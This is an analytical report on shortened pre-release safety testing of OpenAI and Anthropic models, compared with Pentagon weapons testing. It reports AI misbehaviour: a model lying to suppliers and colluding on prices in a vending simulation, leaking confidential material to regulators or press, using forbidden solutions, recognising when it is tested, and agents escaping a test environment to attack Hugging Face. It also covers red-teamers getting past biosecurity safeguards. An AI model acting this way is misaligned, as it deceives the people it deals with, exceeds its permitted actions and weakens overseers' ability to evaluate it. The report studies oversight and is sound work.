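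OpenAI's compressed safety testing became public in July 2024 (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*, 2024). That September, METR, a well-known outside evaluator, still had only six days with o1-preview, and OpenAI launched the model three days after METR stopped testing. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, which concerned the company's own tests.

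### GPT-4.5 and o3

According to the GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI gave METR seven days with an earlier snapshot of the model, and METR ran "quick experiments" on its ability to work alone and do AI research. OpenAI also shared some of its internal results, and METR checked that its own findings were in line with them. METR called this kind of checking a promising direction. It can save time, but it depends on which results the developer chooses to share.

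OpenAI also narrowed its red-teaming of GPT-4.5 by reusing hostile prompts from recent exercises on other models instead of having people attack the new model directly. OpenAI reasoned that the results were still informative because current models did badly on these prompts. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 51% of one set and 46% of another, which supports that point. But people had written the first set to defeat o3-mini, and old prompts may miss a weakness that is new in GPT-4.5.

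There was also a good argument for testing GPT-4.5 less, because a developer can reasonably spend less time checking a new model for dangerous abilities if it is weaker than one already on the market. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and did worse than older models such as o1 on most tests of those abilities. The company had run automated tests throughout training and again on the version it launched. It named no deadline, so the seven days are evidence only of limited outside access.

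The allegations about o3 were more serious. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. By comparison, GPT-4 had received six months of testing. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to the summary in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the approach "reckless" and said "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

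OpenAI released o3 five days later. In the system card, OpenAI reported that METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini spanned 15 days, though METR put the time at three weeks, as miclchen notes. "Days" is therefore misleading for METR, which had at least twice as long with o3 as with GPT-4.5, but it may have been accurate for other testers, since the American and British government institutes also had access and the card doesn't give their times.

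The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change too. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but it did not publish how long any of them had the model. The six months seem to refer to the whole testing period, while the "days" refer to the time some individual testers were given. Even so, eight people are unlikely to be wrong that testing became shorter, and the gap between six months and two or three weeks is probably too large to be explained entirely by the difference in measures.

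The Financial Times' sources also said that OpenAI had narrowed its tests. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models for some safety tests, which means training them further on specialist material, such as biology, to see how much they could help someone determined to misuse them. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older and less capable models. For example, OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Fine-tuning requires custom data and outside experts, which gives a developer short of time a reason to skip it.

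A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing model snapshots that it then continued to train. OpenAI replied that the snapshots were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly because automated tests had made the work more efficient. OpenAI added that no common standard requires fine-tuning tests and that it documents its methods openly.

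Some of these replies are reasonable, since a shorter test can be just as thorough if automation speeds it up. But automation helps least with fine-tuning and expert red-teaming, the slow work that the sources said was missing. OpenAI also didn't deny that some testers had only days. The evidence of shortened testing is therefore fairly strong for o3, though weaker than for GPT-4o, because no one from the company confirmed how long o3's testing lasted.

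### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for testing the model, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic also warns in the model's system card that, while "development timelines remain compressed", teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Anthropic's main worry is that a model with hidden goals could tamper with the tests meant to catch it. The company didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6 because it thought models trained with its current methods were unlikely to have such goals, and it had found no evidence of them. Relying on the lack of evidence is partly circular, since some of that evidence could come from software the model had helped repair. The argument from training methods avoids this problem but depends on how well Anthropic understood its earlier models.

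A mistake is probably more likely than sabotage. If the model fixes a broken test in a way that makes the test slightly too easy or too hard, a tired engineer may approve the change and never notice the difference in the scores.

Anthropic also acknowledges in the card that one test failed to produce a useful result. The test measures whether a model could do harm so rarely that testers would miss it before release. Anthropic concluded that it had not drawn out enough of Opus 4.6's ability to be confident in the result. It had no other test ready and released the model without one. The company doesn't blame the schedule for this, but drawing out more of a model's ability usually takes time.

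Outside testers were also rushed. Apollo Research, a safety lab that studies deception by AI models, received a first snapshot of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. This is the clearest case in the record of an outside evaluation that ended without a conclusion partly for lack of time.

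The same had happened four months earlier with Claude Sonnet 4.5, when Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card that outside testers had worked at "fairly short notice" and with "very rapid turnaround".

Anthropic published the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 after the model's launch. The company had promised such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to depend on subjective judgments about whether a model could replace a junior researcher. For Opus 4.6, it still based that judgment mainly on staff impressions and the employee survey. The public had to rely on the survey until the report came out.

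Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* late, but it wrote in the card that it had already "prepared" the report, so its leaders may have read a draft before they approved the release. The report concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible", which would not have stopped the launch. The delay did affect outsiders. The report says that some external reviewers "will" receive the parts Anthropic removed from the public version, so those reviewers were apparently still waiting for the full argument when customers were already using the model.

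### Models that developers held back

Developers sometimes delay or restrict a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and did not put it on general sale. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic states in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision.

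Anthropic also set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before making an early version of the model widely available inside the company on 24 February. Earlier models had no such review period, though one day is still very short, even by the standards of the table.

At least five weeks then passed before the limited release. Late in the evaluation, Anthropic discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, and it was not confident that it had found all such oversights.

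Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what tests had already found; it did not ask for more time to test. The decision is a good counterexample to the idea that developers always give in to commercial pressure. By June, Anthropic was selling Mythos 5, which it judged to be modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages. On 26 June 2026 it offered the strongest version, Sol, to "trusted partners", according to R&D World, and it planned to continue testing during this preview before a wider release. A staged release gives testers extra weeks before most customers get the model, but early customers take on more of the risk because they start using it before testing is complete.

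In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models in response, Fortune (2026) reported. An attack on another business was hard for the company to ignore. Developers can keep to a schedule much more easily when the only reason for delay is that a test might find a problem.

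### Practice in the second half of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and judged it to be its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities, at which a model can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several checks that came earlier than usual. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent, and OpenAI then restricted its internal use for an initial period. OpenAI also paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security rules.

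These steps let testers stop a model at an earlier stage, which may matter more than a few extra days before launch. But a developer can run a mandatory test in an afternoon, so we can't tell from these steps how long the tests took.

OpenAI revised the card several times in its first month. Six days after the launch, it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and added that finding no failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings. On 22 September, it corrected the scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. These revisions could reflect haste or good record-keeping, and the change log doesn't show which. Having fewer corrections wouldn't show that a company had been more careful, since it might have left its mistakes uncorrected.

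According to Anthropic's cards, METR tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, and their successors. METR's results agreed with the company's conclusion that the models remained well below Anthropic's human researchers and engineers. Each Fable and Mythos pair shares an underlying model, and vetted organisations can use the Mythos version for sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and that only selected American organisations could use the model. A year earlier, Anthropic had described how government researchers received systems at several stages of development and helped it improve its safeguards. The institute can still find problems after a release, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards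 before launch. The restriction to American organisations suggests a reason other than haste, but having no access before release is worse for the institute than having a short deadline.

Evaluators have gained better access in some respects. METR tested earlier snapshots of GPT-4.5 and o3, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it received the final version, a second version without some protections, and the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). It had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams reviewed its report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR doesn't say how many days it had to test the model.

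METR has also begun to study risk outside individual launches. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two broader risk assessments in 2026, one in February and March and another from August to October. Assessments this long don't depend on a single release date, but they also can't stop a developer from releasing a model partway through.

It is unclear how long anyone tested Google's Gemini 4 or the 2026 versions of xAI's Grok. METR's list of evaluation reports includes neither, but this is weak evidence about how well their developers tested them, since the list also omits Fable 5, which METR did test, and GPT-6. METR says xAI has given it access to models. The known testing times are therefore mostly for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that have worked most openly with outside evaluators. They may look worse than their rivals partly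 because they disclose more.

### Who set the deadlines?

Sources that explain why tests were short cite launch dates and commercial rivals. OpenAI's leaders chose the launch date for GPT-4o. The Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, and one summary adds new Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek. Anthropic mentioned only compressed "development timelines". No one has published a reason why METR had only a week to test GPT-4.5 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

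The Pentagon is also an unlikely cause of the early cases, in which developers shortened tests or gave outsiders very little time. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 before the CDAO announced its awards to frontier developers in July 2025, and well before January 2026, when Hegseth wrote the 30-day rule that gave developers a reason to hurry.

Of the main cases, only Opus 4.6 has timing that would fit with Hegseth's memo having shortened testing. Anthropic released it 27 days after the memo, when the military was already using Claude on classified systems, and the UK institute had about half as many working days to test it as it had with Opus 4.5. But the memo's 30-day clock starts at public release, so the rule gave Anthropic no reason to release the model sooner. The UK institute and Apollo also had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, months before the memo. SecureBio, a biosecurity group,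 had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, similar to what outside testers got in 2025. The published testing times don't show that the rule changed how long developers test their public models.

The governments mentioned in these records mostly ask for more testing. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the White House had obtained its promise to test rigorously, and American officials were reviewing GPT-5.6 for security risks when OpenAI postponed its release.

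## What do shorter evaluations miss?

According to TechBriefly's (2025) summary of the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. Testers who had only days with a later model would presumably have missed anything that took that long to find.

Windows Central attributes the account to one unnamed person, and neither summary names the abilities or explains how testers found them. The search itself may have taken two months. But the right expert may have joined late, or OpenAI may have built the right test late, in which case a better-prepared team could have found the same abilities in a week. The story is good evidence that a short test can miss something important, but it doesn't show how long a test needs to be.

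A short evaluation can underestimate a model's abilities, miss bad behaviour, or reveal a problem too late for the developer to fix it. Most of the measurements concern underestimated abilities.

### Underestimated abilities

METR's work on OpenAI's o1-preview is the clearest case. According to OpenAI (2024), METR had access to an early version for about a week, then to o1-preview for six days in September 2024. It gave the model multi-step computer tasks and ran it inside a scaffold, software that lets a model use tools and act on the results.

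With METR's simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models already on the market. After METR adapted the scaffold slightly, for example to select among several options at each step, o1-preview matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so METR would probably not have found them by practising on an older model.

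METR wrote that it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model reasoned and planned well, a little work on the scaffold had already helped a lot, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR thought only a small proportion of them reflected basic limits of the model.

Later figures suggest that METR's original comparison was about right. In data METR published in June 2025, o1-preview succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person about 22 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the margins of error overlap widely. But in September 2024 METR couldn't have known how much it was missing, which a developer needs to know when deciding on a release.

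Testing an unfinished version can also produce scores that are too low. OpenAI gave a near-final version of o1-preview 12 attempts at each hacking challenge in a set, and it solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of the professional-level ones. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%, a large difference for two versions so close together, though OpenAI still rated the model's cyber risk as low. In December 2024, the American and British government testing institutes called their own findings on o1 preliminary and noted that an updated version might produce different ones (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

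Changing the scaffold raised Opus 4.6's best result on one coding task from the equivalent of about a day of expert work to more than a week. Anthropic asked the model to make a piece of low-level AI code run faster. With the standard scaffold, its best result was 190 times the original speed, just under the 200 times that Anthropic thinks would take an expert eight hours. With an experimental scaffold, its best result was 427 times, well above the 300 times that Anthropic equates with 40 hours. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a test of this kind, and it is unclear whether that affected the 427 figure.

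More evaluation effort can also lower an estimate of a model's capability. When Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Opus 4.6, five at first answered that it could already replace a junior researcher, or probably could after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic contacted all five and found that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic does not describe questioning the 11 who had answered no, so the follow-up could only lower the estimate.

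Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks on elicitation, improving the software agent they use for hacking tests, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They changed the agent's tools, its instructions and the way it handles long tasks. The new agent beat their previous best one, although both used the same model. The staff had developed it on a separate set of tasks, so they had not simply tuned it to the test questions.

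Some changes help less. On a standard programming test, Opus 4.6's score rose from 80.8% to 81.4% when Anthropic told it to use its tools more often and write its own checks. It is hard for testers to decide when to stop because they don't know in advance whether the next change will add half a point or double the result.

### Larger budgets and more attempts

Testers also limit how much computing a model may use on each task. They usually count this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was close to a solution.

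AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave models much larger token budgets than usual on private sets of hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so small gains on hard tasks quickly become expensive.

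A smaller token budget can greatly lower headline results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. That length is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it exceeds the longest task in AISI's set, which takes a person 12 hours, according to an AISI article from May 2026. The upward trend among models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

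McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. They raised the token budget and let the models submit further answers after the first, and the gains varied greatly by subject.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain from larger budget, points | Average gain from repeated answers, points |
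|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

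The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The averages also hide large differences between models, and the mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems. Testers already allow large token budgets on the two programming benchmarks, which helps explain why more tokens added so little.

Repeated answers make a model look better partly because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any answer was right. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. This scoring suits hacking tests, since an attacker can see whether an attack worked and try again, but it suits medical advice much less, because a patient may act on the first answer.

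A larger token budget costs more money but need not take many more days. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, and a developer can run thousands of them at the same time. A developer that gets a low score under a deadline because its token budget was too small could often have avoided the problem by paying for more computing.

The exception is a single long run, because each step depends on the one before. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that models use up to about 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours on TerminalBench. At that rate, a run of 50 million tokens would take almost a day. AISI mentions a test in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software, which would take nearly 19 days at the same rate. Real speeds vary a lot, but a one-week deadline could rule out the longest runs however much a developer was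 willing to pay.

### Unseen bad behaviour

A model may misbehave so rarely that testers never see it. If it misbehaves with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate of misbehaviour that testers can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Anthropic ran about 2,400 automated investigations of Opus 4.6. A behaviour that never appeared in them could still occur as often as about once in 800 tests. Pentagon staff entered tens of millions of prompts into GenAI.mil in about five months, and a behaviour that occurred once in 800 prompts would appear 12,500 times in every 10 million. That estimate is probably too high, because the investigations deliberately provoke a model and most office prompts don't. Still, ruling out a one-in-a-million behaviour would take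 about 3 million tests in which it never appeared. As with token budgets, a developer can run most of those tests by using more computing power instead of more time.

Testing safeguards takes more human work. AISI's red-teamers tried to get round the protections against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours for the other. A team that stopped after an hour would have got past the first model's protections but might have declared the second model secure. AISI has found a general way round the safeguards of every system it has tested, so when a brief attempt fails, the most likely explanation is that the testers stopped too soon.

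Some behaviour appears only in long tasks. Andon Labs, an outside testing company, had Opus 4.6 run a vending-machine business for a simulated year to measure its business ability. The model made more money than any before it, but it also colluded on prices, lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it then considered withholding. Anthropic pointed out that the test's instructions to maximise profit were unusually direct. A military user under pressure could give similarly single-minded instructions, and a test of short questions would be unlikely to reveal how the model responds.

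### Findings that come too late to fix

Anthropic's published response to the vending-machine results warned customers to be more careful than with earlier models about telling Opus 4.6 to focus entirely on one narrow measure of success. A warning is the quickest remedy available at the end of an evaluation. Retraining takes longer and changes the model, so testers then have to repeat at least some of their earlier work. They can't safely skip this, because a small difference between versions of o1-preview considerably changed the results between OpenAI's two sets of hacking scores.

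Opus 4.6 had another fault that matters for government users. In simulations of organisations that were hiding serious harm, the model occasionally used its tools to leak confidential material to regulators or the press. Anthropic called this unintended behaviour and an ongoing risk. It recommended against using such models where they have powerful tools and can see what a reasonable person might consider evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. Some classified systems could fit that description. Anthropic knew about the problem, which Opus 4.5 had to a slightly lesser degree, and released the model with a warning, so a longer evaluation would not necessarily have led to a fix.

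OpenAI's outside red-teamers finished their work on GPT-4o about six weeks after its launch, so OpenAI could act on their last findings only after customers already had the model. Such a delay would be a bigger problem for a military variant that the developer can't update after delivery.

Other discoveries can only come after release, because outsiders keep building better scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model. According to AISI, in late 2024 the best outside scaffold raised average success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The gap has since narrowed. When the Pentagon connects a model to software such as Maven, it also puts the model into a new scaffold that the developer may never have tested.

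### When extra days add little

Automation lets testers do in a day what used to take weeks. In 2025, METR spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each of six Chinese models, then ran each model 1,048 times, eight times on each of 131 tasks. It expected five of the six to gain little from a larger token budget, but acknowledged that a better scaffold might have drawn out much more capability. Testers can also automate human work once someone has done it. OpenAI's red-teamers wrote attacks against earlier versions of o1-preview, and OpenAI then re-ran them on the later version.

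Larger budgets also eventually stop helping. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds diminishing returns and a plateau for models from every release period it covers. McFadyen and colleagues found a plateau on HealthBench within the usual budget, but all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Both findings can be true if the plateau for hacking lies beyond the budgets AISI tried. An extra day of testing could therefore be worthless to a developer in medicine but valuable in cybersecurity.

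More time with an old test also doesn't help once models get nearly everything right. Opus 4.6 solved almost 100% of one standard set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic concluded that its cyber tests could no longer track progress. AISI reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its main hacking set, even with a small token budget. Testers then need harder tests. They can build many of these between launches, so a developer who plans ahead doesn't have to find the time during a particular model's evaluation.

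Sometimes a result is hard to interpret. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The higher figure was beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. Running the same tasks for another month would not have made either figure more meaningful.

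A model that recognises a test creates a similar problem. During AISI's three days with Opus 4.6, it mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors. However, when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either predecessor.

Apollo Research saw no serious misbehaviour in its early tests of Opus 4.6, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo could conclude little from the results. Another month might have helped if Apollo had used it to design new tests, but not if it had only repeated the existing ones. A model could also learn to recognise the new tests.

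METR said it based its judgement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on the model's written reasoning and on what OpenAI told it about the model's training and expected abilities, rather than on test scores alone. Its broader risk assessments in 2026 also ran for weeks and weren't tied to a launch. This suggests that METR regards testing before release as necessary but not sufficient.

Testing before release can't prevent harm during the tests. Fortune reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a testing environment. A longer evaluation keeps a dangerous model away from customers, but it also gives the model more time to cause harm inside the company if security is weak.

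### Which tests most need calendar time?

Trials with human participants are the hardest to shorten. Anthropic's virology trials provide some accidental evidence about the effect of time, because the company gave participants a different number of days in each round. In every round, it asked PhD-level experts to plan a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help. Graders then scored each plan and counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18.

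| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Across the three results, people made fewer critical failures when they had more days, even if their model was older. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5 and did better on most of Anthropic's biology tests, but the people using it had one day less and made more critical failures. Anthropic accepts that the different conditions may explain some of the gap. This is weak evidence, because three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. No group came close to Anthropic's danger threshold of fewer than 1.8 failures. But if the pattern is real, cutting a trial from four days to three can lower measured performance by as much as a new model raises it.

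The developer also has to recruit participants beforehand and have experts grade the plans afterwards, so even a short trial can take up most of a month.

Designing new experiments for a model that recognises the old ones is probably the next hardest task to speed up, followed by building a scaffold that suits the model. Testers can't finish either job before they have the model, and they have to see how one attempt fails before they can improve the next. Expert red-teaming is somewhat easier to speed up, because several people can attack different safeguards at once, but a single difficult attack may still take one of them all day. Automated question sets, repeated attempts and known attacks need the least calendar time. With enough computing power, a developer can run nearly all of them in the final week.

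A developer facing a fixed date can start the slow tests early, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, and use automated tests to check that the final version hasn't become more capable. But automated tests are least useful for the abilities that require slow tests.

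## How does the military's own testing fare under fixed dates?

Military testers could catch some of what a hurried developer misses. They can use classified data, real operators and realistic missions, which a developer usually can't do before a public release. They have often found serious faults in weapons programmes, but in many cases only after the Pentagon had bought the product, and officials have sometimes gone ahead despite the faults. The Pentagon has also had far fewer independent testers since May 2025.

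Two bodies publish most of the evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs an independent office that judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

### The F-35

Lockheed Martin began producing the F-35 stealth fighter in 2006, but military testers did not finish its initial operational testing until September 2023. Defence officials call this overlap "concurrency". It gets aircraft to squadrons sooner, but when testers find a fault, the Pentagon may have to modify every aircraft it has already bought. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) warned that the Pentagon was buying up to 152 aircraft a year. At that rate, it would have bought a third of all planned F-35s before deciding that the aircraft was ready for full-rate production.

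GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) attributes the programme's rising costs and delays mainly to concurrency and a lack of knowledge. The estimated cost of acquiring the fleet rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion in 2023, though part of the recent increase came from added upgrades.

According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018), officials planned to decide on full-rate production of the F-35 in October 2019 and fix some critical faults afterwards, although Pentagon policy generally called for fixing such faults first. They argued that it was reasonable to fix some of them during production. They approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years late. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, had reported serious shortcomings in the aircraft a month earlier, according to Defense Daily, but its findings did not stop the approval.

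The F-35's software updates more closely resemble new versions of an AI model. *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of DOT&E's March 2026 annual report, compares the plans for three updates with what happened.

| Update | Test versions planned | Test versions needed | Planned release | Actual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 |
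| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Still undecided |

The only update to arrive on time, 30R07, lacked some of its planned functions. In fiscal 2025 testers wrote 17 reports on faults in 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E saw this as a sign of too little regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. A buyer who replaces an AI model every few months also risks losing functions that used to work.

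In February 2024 the test team stopped its operational testing of 30R08 because the software was too unstable and had critical faults. It resumed limited testing in October, and full operational testing began only in September 2025. In this case the release was delayed, but the operational testing was not dropped.

The Pentagon also accepted aircraft before their software was ready. A hardware upgrade called TR-3 ran into so many problems that new F-35s went into storage. The Pentagon then agreed to take them with software that lacked some combat functions. By the end of September 2025, Lockheed had delivered 158 of these aircraft to US forces, and DOT&E reported that none was ready for combat. A count of deliveries would not show this, which is a good reason to be wary of Hegseth's "deployment velocity" as a measure of success.

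Incentive fees did not work well either. The Pentagon paid Lockheed and other F-35 contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery. All 110 aircraft Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. The fee rules let it earn part of the money even when an aircraft was up to 60 days late.

### Do tests cause delays or expose them?

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) argues that testing usually just reveals flaws in a programme's original plan, though programme managers often blame late deliveries on problems that came up in testing. In its account, a programme wins approval with an optimistic plan that assumes the tests will go well. Testers then find faults, the contractor needs time to fix them, and the programme falls behind schedule. A shorter test would leave the faults for pilots to find later.

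The 30R08 update fits this account, since its developers needed at least ten more versions than they had planned. But testing can also cause delay by itself. By 2022 the F-35's full-rate production decision was more than ten years late, and GAO attributed this largely to problems in building the simulator that testers needed for key trials. Waiving a rule would not have fixed this, because the simulator didn't exist yet. AI testers would face a similar delay if a new model arrived before they had secure computers and realistic test data.

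GAO also criticises the Pentagon's testing because testers often join a programme late, when their findings are expensive to act on. It recommends involving them from the start, testing in repeated rounds and asking users for feedback throughout. GAO found that Pentagon policy included some of these practices for software and urgent purchases, but largely lacked them for the two routes that account for most weapons spending. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

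### Replicator and the Army's command network

Replicator is the clearest example of a programme with a fixed date. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, promised to field thousands of cheap drones and other autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline, only hundreds had been delivered, according to press reports. The Pentagon kept many details secret, so it is unclear whether production, testing or something else held the programme back.

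More is known about the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network of software, computers and radios meant to give commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. By August 2025 the Army had hired Anduril and Lockheed Martin to build competing software prototypes. It rated both low technical risk, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). In September 2025, an internal Army memo advised treating Anduril's prototype as very high risk. It warned that the Army could not control which data each user saw, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. After the memo leaked, the Army said it had already dealt with the problems.

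These two ratings may not contradict each other. The Army called Anduril's prototype low-risk partly because it continued earlier work, so that rating may have been about whether the company could build it, while the memo was about whether the result was safe to use. A buyer in a hurry can easily mistake the first kind of rating for evidence that a system is safe.

Congress noticed that NGC2 had not been proven to do what was promised. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a version of the annual defence bill would withhold half of the system's development money until the Army secretary sent lawmakers a report.

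The Army planned to test the network in monthly exercises from August 2025 to March 2026, a larger rehearsal in May, and a ten-day trial with about 10,000 people in the Mojave Desert in July. Army testers wrote detailed reports after several events and used them to suggest changes. In early 2026 they reported that the communications equipment had held up well, though the exercise had not pushed it to its limits. They left testing with jammed or broken networks, and a closer look at the system's vulnerabilities, for later exercises.

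After the July trial, officials told Military Times (2026) that NGC2 was "ready to scale". Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands one of the test divisions, called it "functional but not optimized". DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army might drop some parts of it, so the trials may have helped to weed out weak components. But the Army asked for $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2026 without an estimate of its lifetime cost or a schedule showing which units would get the network each year up to its 2032 target.

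Frequent trials suit software that changes quickly, and NGC2 is probably the best military example of how to test AI. But an exercise with a fixed date tests only what is ready by then, so tests under the hardest conditions tend to be postponed to the next exercise.

### The test office after the cuts

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink and drop any work the law did not require. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives the main figures from a later GAO audit.

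| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126 authorised | 30 ordered; 45 filled by September 2025 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

DOT&E went from one civilian post for about every two programmes at full strength to one for nearly every four by September 2025. Some programmes left its list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so the drop of 92 can't all be attributed to the cuts. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for the previous four years.

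GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the staff who remained after the cuts had to oversee more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. For about two months they had trouble getting test data because work on a support contract had stopped. They told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, though GAO didn't identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a fault.

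The reorganisation made two changes that matter particularly for AI. It closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, but created a cyber unit that could help test the security of AI systems. As of February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list also included only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which the Pentagon uses to build prototypes and field proven technology quickly. Some DOT&E staff feared that the armed services would use such routes to avoid tests that the law requires for major weapons.

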